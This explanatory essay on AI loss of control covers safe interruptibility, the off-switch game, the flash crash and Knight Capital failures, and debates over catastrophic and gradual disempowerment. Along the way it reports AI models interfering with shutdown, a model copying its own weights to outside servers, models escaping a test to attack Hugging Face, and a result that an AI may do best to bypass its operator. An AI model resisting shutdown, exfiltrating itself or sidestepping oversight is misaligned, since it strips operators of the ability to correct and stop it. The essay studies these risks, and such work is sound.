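Software can restore files if it saved copies, but it can't undo an action that has reached the outside world. Suppose an AI agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong flight, emails the client about the trip and adds it to the operator's calendar. The operator can restore yesterday's calendar in seconds, but the money is gone and the client has read the email. Restoring the calendar also removes the flight from it, so the operator may forget to deal with the booking.

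Operators can also struggle to tell what they are restoring. In one of Yan's episodes, a Codex user resumed and finished their work after an unexpected shutdown. After two more restarts, the newer conversation had disappeared, and the screen showed an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it, because replaying the old step might have repeated actions with real effects.

In a related group of reports, the displayed history jumped back to an earlier point, although the later work was still on disk, because the program failed to read a number stored as 82.0 instead of 82. A software fix prevented new cases but did not repair histories that were already stuck, so some users edited the saved files by hand.

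Yan concludes that before offering to continue, a recovery screen should show which state it will restore and what it will replay. It should also treat the conversation, the files and any outside systems separately, because restoring one doesn't restore the others. In the flight example, the screen could show that the calendar will go back to yesterday but the ticket and the email will remain.

Designers can make some outside actions reversible by delaying them, as Railway did with its 48-hour period for recovering deleted databases. An email program can hold messages for a few minutes before sending them. Actions that have to happen immediately, such as a trade at the current price, can't be delayed, so the operator's only real protection is to approve or limit them beforehand.

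### Does an optimiser have a reason to avoid being stopped?

All these methods work only if the system doesn't act against them. A machine can resist being switched off even without fear or a survival instinct, because it usually can't earn any more reward once it is off.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the example of a warehouse robot to show how interrupting a system that learns from rewards can change what it learns. The robot gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets nothing for the trip. In simplified form, a trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the operator wanted the boxes brought in. A robot that could disable the switch might learn to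 do that instead.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own actions, and to use a learning rule that the replacement doesn't bias. One such rule is Q-learning:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s. The reward just received is r, the next situation is s′, α sets how fast the system learns and γ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The rule uses the best next action even if the operator forces a different one, so an interruption doesn't lower the value of the action before it. A similar rule called Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa removes this problem.

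They call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Their proof for these learning rules assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other, so no mistake is permanent. The robot also has to keep trying every action, so the stop button can't work every time at first. In one version of the proof, a press at step t can fail with probability up to 1 ÷ ln t, which is about 7 per cent after a million steps. The designer can choose a lower failure rate, but the robot then explores less in the situations where people interrupt it.

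The proof also doesn't cover every learning method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which are often used to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) mentions another approach, which is to turn learning off whenever someone presses the button. Some interruptions should affect behaviour. If the operator switches the robot off at two every morning, it ought to put down its box beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave that case open.

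A more basic objection is that safe interruptibility discards useful information. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer chose the right reward. If the reward is wrong and the operator stops the robot just before it hits someone, the robot learns nothing from being stopped and may do the same thing again.

The off-switch game treats the operator's decision as information. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that wants what its operator wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the operator to allow it or press the switch. If U is the action's value to the operator, acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth zero. A rational operator allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth

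E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting for the operator's approval is therefore never worse for the robot than acting immediately. For example, suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6 because the operator will block the bad cases, making them worth 0. This gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

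This changes if the operator makes mistakes. If the operator decides wrongly in a share e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, e has to be below 5 per cent. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer only to an operator who is wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot would also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

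The original analysis of mistaken operators assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and people's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these forms typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to arbitrary ones. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proving that a robot with information the operator lacks may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational operator.

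In one example, an AI has code for deleting some files. Only the operator knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the operator can't tell whether it has old or new code. The operator's best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint policy therefore sometimes leaves the operator out, even though both sides want the same outcome. The operator can safely have the final say if the AI can pass on everything it knows. However, Garber and colleagues also found that giving the operator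 more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the AI defer less.

Both versions of the game assume that the machine shares the operator's goal, that they interact only once, and that asking the operator is no burden. An AI model that has learned to pursue a score doesn't meet the first assumption, and the approval fatigue of people supervising coding agents shows that asking can be a burden. In recent tests, some but not all AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the off switch, the monitor and the backups where the agent can't change them. The Simplex guarantee holds regardless of the main controller's goal, but only if that controller can't alter the monitor.

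## Could loss of operator control become a catastrophe?

An operator who loses control of one server room loses some servers. To become a catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole society that people can't readily repair, a failure would have to spread, or continue after people tried to stop it. The argument that this could happen has five main premises:

1. People give adaptive systems more and more important work.
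2. The systems act faster than people can intervene.
3. Many copies of a system share the same flaw.
4. Systems react to one another, so one failure can set off others.
5. People come to depend on the systems, which makes switching them off costly.

Financial markets are a good test case because their programs are fast and connected, and regulators have published detailed accounts of two large failures. But the programs involved mostly followed fixed rules, so these failures are better evidence about the effects of speed and connection than about the effects of learning.

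### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when US share prices were already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. This account comes from a summary of the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

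Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon began reselling the contracts to each other, which raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In simplified form, if other traders exchange m contracts for each one the program sells, its sales in the next minute are

0.09 × (1 + m)

times its sales in the last, so they grow whenever m is greater than about 10. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

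*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini's price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. About a third of that fall came in the last 15 seconds. The paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

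Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. The sudden fall triggered pauses that many trading firms had built into their own programs. Some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. Other firms withdrew completely. With so few buyers and sellers left, some trades went through at a cent a share and others at $100,000.

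The exchange's pause worked because it stopped both buyers and sellers. The firms' pauses removed buyers but left other people's sell orders in place. A safeguard that protects one firm can therefore harm the market if many firms use it at once.

Most of the damage was reversible. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Circuit breakers that halt the whole market already existed, but the fall did not trigger them. Five weeks later the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10 per cent in the previous five.

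### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was designed to keep sending orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

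In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on the SMARS servers but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg with no working counter to stop it.

While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, and less than a year later its parent company merged with another trading firm.

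From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the flow of orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic connection could have stopped SMARS almost at once.

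Knight's staff looked for the fault while SMARS continued trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones, but Knight bore most of the loss.

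### How well the five premises hold

Both cases strongly support the idea that speed makes losing control more dangerous, since people were too slow to respond. But the five-second pause was automatic, and a working limit at Knight would have been too. Fast systems are therefore most dangerous when stopping them depends on a person, or when the designers didn't foresee which limit would be needed.

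The flash crash is also clear evidence that systems react to one another. The selling program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders' programs behaved much as usual. Tests of each program alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

Shared flaws make systems fail together. Suppose that 1,000 companies each use a system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, there is about one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the systems have the same flaw and the same event triggers it, all 1,000 fail on the same day, about once in 1,000 days. The average number of failures per day is the same, but nobody has a working system to fall back on. Three Waymo cars entering the same closed work zone were a small example. At Knight, differences between the servers limited the fault until staff made all the servers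 alike.

The evidence is mixed on whether people give adaptive systems more important work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes economic incentives and competition that push companies to adopt AI early and spend less on safeguards. But people also take work away from these systems, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Dependence raises the amount of evidence that managers need before they stop a system. If a faulty system does H of harm an hour and stopping it costs C an hour, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is greater than

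C ÷ H.

Suppose H is $1 million. While the company still has staff who can do the work by hand, C might be $10,000, so managers need only suspect a 1 per cent chance of a fault. Once those staff have left or lost their skill, C might be $500,000, and managers would have to think the chance was at least 50 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems are similarly hard to fix after release, because repairs disrupt the work that relies on them.

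Even if all five premises are true, a catastrophe doesn't necessarily follow, because the harm must also be severe and hard to reverse. Finance is unusually well protected on both counts, because exchanges can cancel a trade, and when they don't, one trader's loss is often another's gain.

### Circuit breakers for grids and weapons

Barrett and colleagues list power grids, financial systems and nuclear command among the critical systems where losing control of AI could lead to catastrophe. A pause works less well in power grids and nuclear command than in finance.

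A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so it can't pause for five seconds and then resume. Automatic switches disconnect overloaded lines, but the power then flows through the remaining ones. Suppose two lines can carry 100 units each and are carrying 60. If one disconnects, the other has to carry 120, so it disconnects too. Grid operators guard against this by keeping spare capacity, and in an emergency they can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. These measures are equivalent to a circuit breaker, but they can leave some people without power, and that can't be undone afterwards.

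No institution can halt both sides' weapons at once, the way a stock exchange can halt all trading. A country that pauses its own weapons may leave itself open to attack, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. Williams and Yampolskiy add that an accident with an autonomous weapon is especially dangerous because the machine kills even when it works correctly. The nearest equivalent to a trading halt is a delay before firing, such as a rule that a person must approve each attack. But a military that expects an attack within minutes has a strong reason to shorten the delay.

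AI agents fall in between. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can stop every copy, although this also stops the work of all its customers. It can't stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly affects others. Operators can't understand the combination of events while it is happening. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain the theory, organisations face a dilemma because letting local staff make decisions loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while central control reduces complexity but tightens the coupling.

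Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. Karl Weick identified several features they share, including backup equipment, constant training (often in simulators), and a culture in which staff watch for early signs of trouble. They also partly avoid Perrow's dilemma, because local staff make the decisions while shared training and goals keep those decisions consistent.

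Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two positions by considering how long an accident would take to happen. An accident that is certain to happen eventually may not matter if the system is likely to be retired first. For example, a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year has only a 0.4 per cent chance of one in 40 years. But among 1,000 such plants, the chance of at least one in that time is 98 per cent. Both sides can therefore be right, because a risk that is small for a single well-run plant can be large across an industry.

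The risk may also change over the years. A good safety record makes people complacent, and staff gradually depart from written procedures to save time, a process Scott Snook called practical drift. This loosens the coupling, because each group works in its own way. When an emergency then requires the groups to work closely together, they are no longer prepared to do so. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that high-reliability research explains how organisations resist this decline, and Perrow's theory explains what can happen if they fail.

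This account is plausible but hard to test, because defenders of high-reliability research can say after any accident that the organisation was no longer highly reliable. The finance cases suggest that both theories have some value. Knight had drifted for nine years, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. The flash crash fits Perrow's theory better, because no single firm was responsible for how all the programs would interact.

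Adaptive automation makes the methods of high-reliability organisations harder to use. Training is less useful if the system changes afterwards, and backup equipment is less useful if it runs a copy of the same model.

### What loss of control means for a society

Experts don't agree on how serious an incident must be to count as a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, even though laws already use the term. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

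The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

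Suppose an AI agent ignores its operator's stop commands for an hour, until someone cuts off its access. This arguably meets the EU wording, because the operator couldn't reliably shut the agent down, but it falls far short of the 2026 report's definition. A broad definition gives regulators early warnings but also many trivial reports, since almost any chatbot that evades a rule could qualify. A narrow definition avoids the trivial reports, but by the time an incident qualifies, it may be too late to act.

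*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition for planning emergency responses, and treats "extremely costly" recovery separately from "impossible" recovery. Preparation, such as keeping manual systems in working order, can make an extremely costly recovery easier. If recovery is impossible, only prevention helps. The outcome could still range from extinction to a future worse than the one people would have chosen.

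The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system undermines control, for example by disabling a monitor. In passive loss, people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they stop exercising control, even though the AI does nothing to prevent them from doing so.

Gradual disempowerment is a form of passive loss of control that affects a whole civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describe people becoming "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" through many small changes. The economy, culture and governments could each stop serving human preferences because their incentives change. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. That reason would be weaker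 if most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

A stop button does not help with this problem, because there is no single system to stop. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. One objection is that most people have never had much influence over economies or governments. To answer it, researchers would have to show that people's influence falls as AI use grows, for example that elections have less effect on policy where governments depend more on AI.

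### One scale or two?

Chin and colleagues treat everyday and catastrophic losses of control as points on one scale. In their view, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) likewise describes loss of control as varying in severity and over time, and on this view small incidents are useful warnings.

Evidence on how much rarer incidents become as they get more severe would help test this. If incidents that cost ten times as much are only five times as rare, each tenfold step in cost adds twice as much total harm as the one before, and the largest incidents are the main concern. If they are 20 times as rare, each step adds half as much. Small incidents would also need to have the same causes as large ones to help predict them. Counting scratches on cars, for example, doesn't help predict bridge collapses,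 even though both can be measured by repair cost.

Others think catastrophe requires a different kind of system, one that is highly capable and has goals that conflict with people's. *Signals in the Noise* traces this view to earlier AI safety literature, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly lists three conditions for severe loss of control: a system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that allows it. The report, published in February, judged that existing systems did not pose an immediate risk, partly because they couldn't work alone for long enough.

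That judgement became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, studied the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it "all came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel also found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty about one reassuring.

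The strongest support for this position would be an AI system that kept working against competent people trying to stop it, for example by copying itself to computers they didn't control. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own code and parameters to new servers. A severe catastrophe caused by simple programs reacting to one another would count against the position, because it wouldn't have involved a capable system with conflicting goals. The flash crash was this kind of chain reaction, but it was far too small to settle the question.

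Sceptics doubt that either chain reactions or hostile goals will lead to catastrophe. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely, or unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Finance offers some support for the sceptics, since both failures ended within an hour and regulators added safeguards soon after the flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably have little effect on how well markets allocate resources and risks.

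But markets close every afternoon, and the programs in 2010 and 2012 didn't resist being stopped. The sceptics' case would be stronger if people and automatic safeguards contained failures just as quickly once AI systems worked in power grids, hospitals and armies, where pauses are harmful. It would be much weaker if people recognised a dangerous failure, agreed to stop it, and still couldn't for weeks.
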